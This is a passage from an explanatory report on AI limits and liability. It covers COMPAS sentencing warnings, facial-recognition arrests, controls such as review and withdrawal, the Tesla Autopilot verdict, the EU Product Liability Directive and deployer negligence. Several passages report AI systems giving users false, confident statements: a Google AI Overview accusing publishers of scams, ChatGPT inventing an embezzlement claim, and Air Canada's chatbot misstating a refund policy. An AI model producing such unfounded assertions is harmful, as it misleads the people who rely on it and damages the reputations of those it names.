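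In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges could use the scores. A judge may consider them but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what other factors support the sentence. The court also required pre-sentence reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings. These tell the judge that:

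- the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- its users must keep monitoring and readjusting it as populations change.

These are knowledge limits, and they are more specific than the usual disclaimer. But a judge who reads them still doesn't know how far to discount a particular score. "Not validated in Wisconsin" could mean that the tool is slightly less accurate there or nearly useless. A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that the warnings would probably not make judges much more sceptical, partly because they don't indicate how serious the criticisms are.

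The evidence on whether such warnings change decisions is mostly indirect. In the experiment with law school admission questions, a standing disclaimer helped on one task but not on another, and the participants were not judges. Police experience is closer to the courtroom and less encouraging. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that a warning can make matters worse even when police heed it, because the additional steps they take, such as arranging a lineup, can compound the unreliability of the match.

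However, wrongful arrests can't prove that warnings are useless, because they are only the cases where a warning failed. Nobody counts the detectives who read the notice and dropped a weak lead. A state could learn more by giving judges the same practice cases with and without the warnings and comparing the sentences they impose.

### The Minab school strike

Far less is known about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's military system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*,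 Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

If the press accounts are right, people acted on information about the site that had once been accurate but was out of date. That would be a failure to check the age of the data, which could happen with or without AI. The figure of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have worked at once. Until the findings are public, the strike is poor evidence for or against any particular safeguard.

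### Five controls, from weakest to strongest

Organisations can choose among five main controls. The list below starts with those that depend least on a busy person remembering the limit and deciding to respect it.

A written rule stops mistakes by people who would respect the limit if they knew about it. It fails when people don't know the rule or have a reason to ignore it. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that matches from stored images were intelligence, not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In New York, the Legal Aid Society (2025) accused the NYPD of circumventing its own policies. A rule about a police force's own searches may also fail to cover outputs from other organizations' systems. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's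 system matched his face (Burt, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026).

**A second reviewer** can catch mistakes that one person makes through carelessness or haste, but only if the review happens. About a third of the 26,000 NYPD analyses went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. This figure doesn't measure how many matches were wrong, and some of those searches may have produced no candidate to review.

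Reviewers can also approve nearly everything. Hoodline (2026) reports on an audit of NYPD street stops, which did not involve AI. Supervisors judged 99% of the stops lawful, while a court-appointed monitor found only 89% lawful. By the monitor's count, the supervisors caught at most one in 11 unlawful stops. A second reader who sees the same two similar faces, along with a colleague's opinion, is likely to repeat the first reader's mistake. At the hospital, the second doctor should therefore read the bedside image before seeing the software's result or the first doctor's answer.

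**Requiring independent evidence** stops people from acting on a wrong output that looks convincing to everyone. A useful test is whether the evidence would point to this suspect even if the software had never named them. Fingerprints and phone location data pass this test, but a lineup of faces chosen for their resemblance does not. For the X-ray software, a chest ultrasound would pass, but running the same image through the software again would not.

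People get around this control by counting weak evidence as independent, or by omitting the match from their account of the investigation. The judge in Osorio's case found "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Ordinary legal standards don't always require independent evidence. A judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup. Under Detroit's later, stricter rule, police can't request a warrant based only on a match and a lineup, so they will sometimes have to leave a correct match unused.

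**A technical lock on the operating domain** makes the system reject inputs or uses outside its limits, even when nobody remembers the manual. British inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, many of which software could reject automatically. The rule that rejects X-rays from portable machines is also a technical lock.

A lock can fail to detect a use outside the limits. If a technician enters the wrong machine type, the lock lets the bedside image through. NYPD investigators reportedly used public photos of well-known people in place of photos of suspects, against department policy. An image quality filter would probably accept such a photo because it is sharp and shows one face. Providers may also decide against a lock, as Tesla did when it chose not to restrict its Autopilot driver assistance to suitable roads. And a lock on inputs doesn't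 stop a detective from misreading a properly obtained match, so for facial recognition the evidence requirement may protect people better, even though it ranks lower in the order.

**Withdrawal** removes the system from a task or from the organisation. It prevents failures nobody anticipated, which the other controls mostly cannot. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

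Even a ban has gaps. A city that bans only its own searches could still receive results from the NYPD, which accepts search requests from other law enforcement agencies. A ban on searches by the three Maryland forces might not have protected Kimberlee Williams, because her name came from an email list. Withdrawing a system also means losing its correct answers, including when police use it to identify a dead person or someone with memory loss. A hospital can limit that loss by withdrawing the X-ray software only from bedside use.

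Deciding whether to switch off a system is easier if the organisation has agreed on a threshold beforehand. NIST suggests setting a maximum tolerable risk, above which an organisation does not deploy a system or retires it early. It adds that people's financial or reputational interests should not sway the decision, so the manager who bought the software is a poor choice to make it alone.

### Rechecking after an update

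All of these controls depend on test results for a particular version of the software. After an update, the hospital needs to repeat the test for each condition before any doctor sees the new output. It also needs to check that the lock still blocks bedside images, since an update can change how the software reads the file.

Comparing totals isn't enough, even within one condition, because two versions with similar totals can miss different cases. Suppose the hospital runs both versions on the same 200 bedside images with a collapsed lung, and the old one finds 152 and the new one 150. The new version may have found nine collapses that the old one missed, and missed 11 that the old one found. If those 11 are large collapses near a chest tube, doctors who learned to trust the software on such images will now be wrong to do so. Someone has to look at the changed results one by one, rewrite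 the limit statement if the changes form a pattern, and show doctors examples.

A system's limits can change without a software update. In the earlier example, a database of 10 million people produced about ten false matches per search. If the police force doubles the database, it should expect about 20. A new camera or a lower match threshold is also a reason to retest. According to the NYPD's policy, NIST routinely evaluates the facial recognition technology the department uses. Such tests are useful for comparing algorithms, but they can't measure how well the department's own investigators choose among candidate matches for a face in a dark, grainy video.

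### Warning signs in everyday use

Between retests, the deployer can watch how people use the system. An override rate near zero is a well-known warning sign, but it has to be read alongside the error rate. If operators override a share $o$ of outputs, and a share $e$ of outputs is wrong, the share of errors they catch is at most

$$\frac{o}{e}$$

and it reaches that level only if every override is justified. In the earlier example of 1,000 bedside images, the software missed 24 collapses and raised 45 false alarms, for a total of 69 errors. If doctors override ten results, they have caught at most 14% of the errors. On a task where the software makes one error in 1,000 cases, the same ten overrides would mean that doctors rejected at least nine correct results.

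Other signs are just as ambiguous, so each should prompt someone to look at a sample of cases before drawing conclusions.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept results within seconds | They are not examining the case | The cases are easy, or the doctor had already read the image |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | The review is a formality | The first reader has already removed the weak cases |
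| The share of bedside images rises | Staff use the software outside its tested conditions | The company has since tested it at the bedside |
| Later notes do not mention the software | Colleagues take its output for a human finding | The doctor reached the diagnosis without it |
| Use rises after a staffing cut | The software has taken over decisions it was supposed to support | The hospital is treating more patients |

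The hospital can only see these signs if it records the input, the software version, the output, the operator's decision, the time taken and the eventual diagnosis. The New York City watchdog that examined the NYPD's use of facial recognition found gaps in record keeping, training and oversight, according to The Chief. The eventual diagnosis is the hardest to collect, because patients whom the hospital wrongly sends home may go elsewhere when they get worse. A hospital that counts only the errors it hears about will underestimate $e$ and overestimate the share of errors its doctors catch. It could correct for this by having a radiologist reread a random sample of accepted results every month, including those marked "no collapsed lung".

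## When the provider is liable

Suppose the software marks a patient's bedside X-ray "no collapsed lung", the emergency department sends the patient home, and the patient comes back close to death. The patient can sue both the hospital and the company that made the software. The case against the company will depend largely on what its own test on bedside X-rays found, what it told the hospital, and whether it could have built the software to reject the image.

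### How a written limit changes each product claim

In the United States, a patient can bring all three kinds of product claim (manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn) at once.

Manufacturing defect claims are probably rare for software because copies of a program are normally identical. But a damaged file could leave one hospital with a version that misses 40% of collapses at the bedside. The documented miss rate of 24% would then help the patient's claim, because it shows how an undamaged copy performs.

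In a design defect claim, the patient argues that the design is unreasonably dangerous and usually points to a better one the company could have chosen. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's rules. A manufacturer doesn't insure the public against every foreseeable accident and need not sell the safest possible design. The claimant needs expert testimony and must show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury. A documented limit can help either side, because it shows that the company told its customers about the danger, but also that it knew about the danger when it decided not to add a lock.

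To win a failure-to-warn claim in Florida, the patient must prove that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. An adequate warning makes the possible consequences apparent and is forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care. The limit statement about bedside images would probably meet this standard, but the "Performance may vary" sentence mentions neither the bedside nor a missed collapse. Manufacturers have no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or already known to the user. For medical products, US courts usually ask whether the manufacturer warned the doctor, since patients rarely see the manual.

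Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Under Florida law, someone who never read a warning generally can't claim that its wording caused the injury, unless a flaw in the warning kept them from reading it. If the junior doctor never opened the manual, the patient's lawyer would have to argue that putting the limit on page 41 was the flaw that kept the doctor from reading it.

| Claim | Specific limit | "Performance may vary" | No limit stated |
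|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Gives a figure to compare the faulty copy with | Gives nothing to compare | The patient has to find the figure in the company's test reports |
| Design defect | Shows that the company knew of the danger, and that it told customers | Helps neither side much | The company may say it did not know, and the patient may reply that an ordinary test would have revealed it |
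| Failure to warn | A strong defence if the limit reached the doctor | A weak defence | The patient's best case, if a warning would have changed the doctor's decision |

### Why a warning may not excuse the design

US courts often treat a company's specific warning as only one consideration in judging a product's design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design when the manufacturer could reasonably have removed the danger.

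One reason is that users have to obey a warning every time they use the product. Suppose doctors obey the bedside warning 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 bedside images marked "no collapsed lung", they accept 500 without looking. At the earlier rate of 2.7% wrong negative results, about 14 of those 500 patients have a collapsed lung. The company can predict this lapse rate quite well, though not which doctor will lapse. If the software refused images from portable machines, a doctor would have to read all 500, and at the skill level assumed earlier would find about ten of the 14 collapses.

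The injured person may also never have had a chance to read the warning, since patients don't see the manual and neither do pedestrians hit by somebody else's car.

However, the patient has to propose a design that is better overall, and a complete lock might not be. In the seeded test example, doctors found 81 of 100 collapses at the bedside with the software's help and 75 without it. The company could fairly say that with a lock, doctors would miss six more collapses in every hundred. The patient's lawyer would do better to propose software that still reports the collapses it finds on bedside images but never displays "no collapsed lung". On the same figures, doctors would find about 87, provided they did not take the absence of a report as reassurance.

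Foreseeability also limits the claim. Any company selling software to hospitals can foresee its use with a portable X-ray machine, but may not foresee a vet using it on a dog. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says product liability law has long faced the question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. A Florida jury had to answer that question about a car in 2025.

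### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from Boca Raton to Key Largo in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. McGee was on the phone with an airline, dropped the phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

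McGee never denied being distracted. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone," and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. The two sides disagreed about which Autopilot features still worked after that.

Tesla had documented the relevant limit. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road where people often walk and park, yet Tesla's software let drivers switch Autopilot on there. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they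 designed them. Tesla did not respond. (It contends that the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ultimately rejected the recommendation.)

Tesla also had data showing that McGee was using Autopilot badly. When a driver ignored repeated alerts, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in three months and often reset the system this way. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one alert away from another.

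### What the judge left to the jury

The estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court in 2021. Tesla moved the case to federal court, which later combined it with a separate suit by Angulo. Tesla then asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case without a trial, but in June 2025 she let the design and warning claims go to a jury.

Tesla's best argument on design was causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that confining Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. One conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have missed that stop sign without it. Bloom replied that an injury can have several substantial causes. There was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention with a better design. One expert thought that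 a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

The complacency theory is plausible and matches the research on over-reliance, but nobody can repeat the drive to test it. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, which supports the theory, but he also said that watching for stop signs was his job.

On the warning claim, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She decided that reasonable people could disagree, partly because of Autopilot's name and what Tesla had told the public. In one commercial, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he had probably watched videos of people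 driving Teslas without using their hands.

McGee admitted that he had not read the manual's warnings, which could have ended that part of the claim under Florida's rule. The plaintiffs answered that the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen and was hard to access. They also said that Tesla had not properly told drivers that Autopilot was still a test version, and that the car's alerts did too little to keep drivers attentive. A hospital whose software manual is on an intranet might have a similar complaint about access.

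### Verdict and appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensatory damages totaled about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Stempel, 2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

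The plaintiffs were bystanders, which mattered because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing from Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. An earlier jury had cleared the company in a case involving a driver who had been drinking.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

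Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective. It told Bloom that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In its post-trial motion, Tesla also argued that better warnings would not have prevented the crash, and that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's statements, dissimilar accidents or Tesla's handling of the crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

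Several outside groups filed briefs for Tesla on July 9, 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to throw out the punitive damages, or at least reduce them to three times "the net compensatory damages". They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that Bloom failed to apply a cap in Florida law.

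The effect of that cap depends on whether it multiplies Tesla's share or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would reduce the $200 million award by about $72 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, so the award would stand. The word "net" suggests that the states mean Tesla's share.

Business groups also object to the liability finding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the verdict would create a duty to add safety features that were not standard in the industry. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, says the verdict holds a 2019 car to today's standards. This concern about hindsight is reasonable in general, but it is weaker for the restriction to suitable roads, because the accident investigators had recommended such a limit before McGee bought the car and Tesla had already defined those roads in its own manual.

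The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them. Capriel's *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages over another fatal 2019 crash because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. Legislators may also change the rules. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

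### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to make such claims easier. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products. The new Directive matters more for AI because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

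Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless, and they remain responsible for defects that arise while the product is under their control. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives the example of a company that fails to supply a security update. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the patient could claim against the X-ray company, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract.

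A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. Under the Directive's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, some misuse is foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The recitals also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The X-ray company's statement of limits would therefore be relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

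A bystander would also recover more than in Florida. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person because someone else contributed to the harm, although it can try to recover part of the money from that person. On facts like those in *Benavides*, the carmaker might have to pay all of the compensation instead of 33%. (The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award.)

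Patients have often struggled to prove such cases because the company holds the test results. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it instead of handing over thousands of raw files. One obvious document to request would be an internal report showing that the software misses 24% of collapses at the bedside. If the company refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.

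Other presumptions can help even when the company cooperates:

- A court can presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.
- If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, a court can presume that the defect caused it.
- In technically complex cases, a court can presume a defect, causation or both. The claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving the point despite the disclosure, and must show that it is likely.

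The rule for complex cases seems to fit neural networks well, because often nobody can explain why one missed a particular collapse. But a single miss doesn't make a defect likely, since every X-ray tool and every radiologist misses some. The patient would want to show that the software fails far more often on bedside images and that the company let it report on them anyway. A breach of mandatory safety rules also leads to a presumption of defect, so poor instructions for use could count against a provider once Article 13 of the AI Act applies. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

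A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence shouldn't help a company that never tested its system on bedside images, because an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. It may matter more for failures that nobody yet knows how to look for.

EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August. Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Directive does not apply directly, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue under the old rules for a while.

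National laws will also differ. Finland excludes the defence based on the state of knowledge. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who are defence lawyers, note that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for complex cases, which may make the presumption easier to use there. They question whether the Directive allows this change, and they expect claimants to choose the country with the most favourable law.

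### "Users were told it can be wrong"

Many AI providers hope that a general disclaimer will protect them in court. Courts in Munich and Georgia have reached opposite conclusions about whether it does. Both cases concern damage to reputation, so they are only a rough guide to a case about a missed diagnosis.

The Munich case began in January 2026, when two related publishers found that a Google search for one of their names together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary above the search results. Google's autocomplete suggested the word. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also connected them with unrelated, disreputable companies, although none of the linked pages made that connection. The publishers complained by letter, by email and through Google's online form. More than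 three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for further information.

In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had composed new claims in its own words and only Google controlled the AI.

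Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people can understand without reading the article. The overview itself contained no notice that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They were also concerned that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue over the invented connection, because no other website had made it.

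In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and ChatGPT falsely answered that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons Cason gave for the ruling. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Cason found, in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he supplied. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he had not believed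 the output.

The other reasons did not depend on how a reader would understand the output. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. According to Gibson Dunn (2025), which represented OpenAI, he had not shown even negligence. He would therefore have lost even if OpenAI had never displayed a warning, so the case supports disclaimers less than it first appears to.

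| | Google in Munich | OpenAI in Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | An order to stop | Damages |
| Who could see the statement | Potentially anyone who ran the search | One journalist, who did not believe it |
| Warning about errors | None in the overview itself | Repeated, and partly specific to the request |
| Whether the claimant had to prove fault | No | Yes |

Swapping the facts helps separate the two influences. If Google's overview had come before the Georgia judge, the reasonable-reader argument would have been much weaker, because the overview gave a confident answer without a warning. Google's slow response to the complaints might also have helped prove negligence. But the publishers would still have needed to prove fault to get damages, which the Munich court did not require.

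If the Munich judges had heard the case about ChatGPT's answer to Riehl, Walters would not have had to prove fault, but the judges would still have had ChatGPT's warnings before them. The outcome is hard to predict. Their general point about further research suggests that a disclaimer would not help much, but they also relied on the absence of any notice. Much of the disagreement about disclaimers therefore comes from the different facts of the two cases. Differences in the law explain why Walters faced two further obstacles that the publishers did not.

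Riehl could tell from the message about the link that this particular summary had no basis, much as a doctor knows when to check if a warning appears only on bedside images. But the patient doesn't see even a specific warning, just as Walters didn't see ChatGPT's warnings to Riehl.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), but no appeal ruling had appeared by early December. No appeal seems to have followed in *Walters*. Other German courts are divided. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and competition claims over AI search summaries because it thought users understand that the summaries come from other websites. But Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists decisions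 from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point towards the Munich court's view. The losing side in the Hamm case can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry far more weight than any of these.

Both sides have sensible policy arguments. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, observes that a company would be liable for errors in summaries by human writers, and that excusing AI would reward companies for replacing those writers with something cheaper and less accurate. The law firm Grünecker worries that treating every output as the provider's own statement would lead providers to block too much. The judges in the Munich case raised a possible compromise, which is to require Google to check a statement only after someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. Such a rule would suit a false statement about a business,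 which can stay online for months, but would do little for a patient whom the emergency department has already sent home.

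## When the deployer or the operator is liable

The patient whom the emergency department sent home can also sue the hospital and the doctor. These claims are usually for negligence, so the patient has to show that one of them was careless. The software's mistake doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because even a careful doctor can follow a wrong result.

### Duty, standard of care, breach and causation

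Duty is rarely disputed, since doctors and hospitals plainly owe their patients a duty of care. The standard of care is what a reasonable person in the same role would have done with the information available at the time, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. The standard makes little allowance for inexperience. In 1971, for example, an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. A junior doctor therefore can't rely simply on the defense that nobody taught them to read bedside images, but could often meet the standard by calling a radiologist, if one is on call.

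A doctor who falls short of that standard breaches the duty, but the patient must still show that the breach probably caused the harm. In the earlier example, doctors working alone would find 18 of the 24 collapsed lungs that the software misses. If the doctor never looked at the image, there is a 75% chance that looking would have revealed the collapse, which is enough if earlier treatment would have helped. The claim can be harder to prove against a hospital that failed to display the bedside warning. If the warning would have made the doctor call a radiologist 60% of the time, and the radiologist would have seen the collapse 80% of the time, the chance that the warning would have helped is 48%, which is less than even. Judges and juries rarely calculate like this, and some legal systems compensate patients for a lost chance, but each added step weakens the claim.

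In the United States and Britain, an employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. Under German tort law, the employer is liable only if it was also at fault, but the law presumes that fault unless the employer disproves it.

### Following or overriding the software

| | The software is right | The software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | Usually no harm, so no claim | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have doubted or checked the result, and doing so would have prevented the harm |
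| **The doctor overrides it** | Liable if the reasons for overriding it were poor, and following it would have prevented the harm | Usually no harm, so no claim |

If the software wrongly shows "no collapsed lung", a doctor who heard faint breath sounds on one side and sent the patient home anyway has a weak defence. A doctor who examined the patient, read the image carefully and found nothing has a good one, even though both followed the same wrong result. A false alarm can also cause harm, for example if a doctor puts a chest tube into a healthy patient without confirming the diagnosis.

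If the doctor overrides a correct alarm, the lawyers will argue about the doctor's reasons. "I checked with ultrasound and saw no collapse" is a much better reason than "it's always going off". But a decision made for a good reason can still turn out badly, and the doctor isn't negligent merely because the software was right.

The two "no claim" boxes depend partly on luck. A doctor who accepts every result without looking is careless every time but owes nothing until someone is harmed. A hospital therefore learns little about its operators' habits from negligence claims, which is one reason to run seeded tests.

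*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Price, Gerke and Cohen, points out that a doctor who gives standard treatment is usually safe from liability, whatever the AI recommended, while a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from standard treatment takes a legal risk. They worry that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. The incentive could reverse if following the AI becomes standard practice, because a doctor who ignored it would then be departing from the standard.

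### Which precautions a deployer has to take

A hospital can be negligent in how it organises work, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) analyses the duty to organise work carefully under German law. Employers must select, instruct and supervise their staff with care, do much the same for their machines, and coordinate the two. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires only precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable", and Mayrhofer uses research on over-reliance and under-reliance to help clarify what those words mean.

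A precaution is possible if experts know of a workable one. Mayrhofer draws the following from experiments:

| Precaution | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Operators record their own view first | Physicians seemed to ignore wrong advice more often when they had already assessed the case |
| A second AI system gives advice | People followed one system's wrong advice less often when another gave correct advice |
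| Training covers how to check both the AI's view and one's own | Physicians who disagreed with an AI often checked only one of the two |
| Operators learn why the task matters | People seemed to do better when told that their work would make autonomous vehicles safer |
| The system's reasoning is explained | People seemed more open to a recommender after a detailed explanation |

The physicians were 77% accurate without AI and 55% accurate when it gave them wrong advice. People also over-rely on AI when the task is easy. In another of the experiments, people had to pick the item that matched another in length, and got about 98% right on their own. They still followed wrong advice 27% of the time when they thought it came from an AI and 19% when they thought it came from people.

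People trust an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, so an employer might reduce under-reliance by hiding its past errors or pretending that a human gave the advice. Both measures would be dishonest, and Mayrhofer rules out such measures where the law requires openness, because a precaution must also be legally possible.

To decide which precautions are reasonable, Mayrhofer starts from a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

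$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of that harm. A precaution that only reduces the risk should count only for the harm it prevents.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 bedside images a year, 100 of which show a collapsed lung, and each missed collapse causes €50,000 of harm on average. In the earlier example, raising doctors' resistance to wrong advice from 65% to 90% saved between four and five diagnoses, worth about €225,000. If a specific warning and some training could achieve that for €20,000, the hospital would be negligent not to pay for them. A night radiologist at €400,000 would cost too much if the only benefit were less over-reliance. But the radiologist would also find collapses that both the software and the junior doctor miss. If the radiologist caught, in total, 12 of the 19 collapses that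 the doctor and software currently miss when working together, that would prevent €600,000 of harm, and the hospital would have trouble justifying a decision not to hire one.

Making doctors answer first, the precaution with perhaps the best-known evidence, fails the test on the figures used earlier. Doctors who answered first found no more collapses at the bedside and missed three more per hundred on standing images. A judge who required this precaution because it worked in an experiment could make patients worse off. Mayrhofer acknowledges this kind of trade-off in training, where experience with a reliable system can make people complacent, while seeing it fail can make them distrust it or help them understand when to trust it.

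Mayrhofer would also demand more of large, wealthy organisations than of small ones. This makes sense for expensive precautions, but patients at a small clinic have just as much to lose. A small clinic can stop using the software at the bedside, and it loses little by doing so if its doctors can read those images without it.

### Companies and their chatbots

Customers who rely on a company's chatbot, unlike doctors, aren't expected to know the subject. The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought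 two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the week and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

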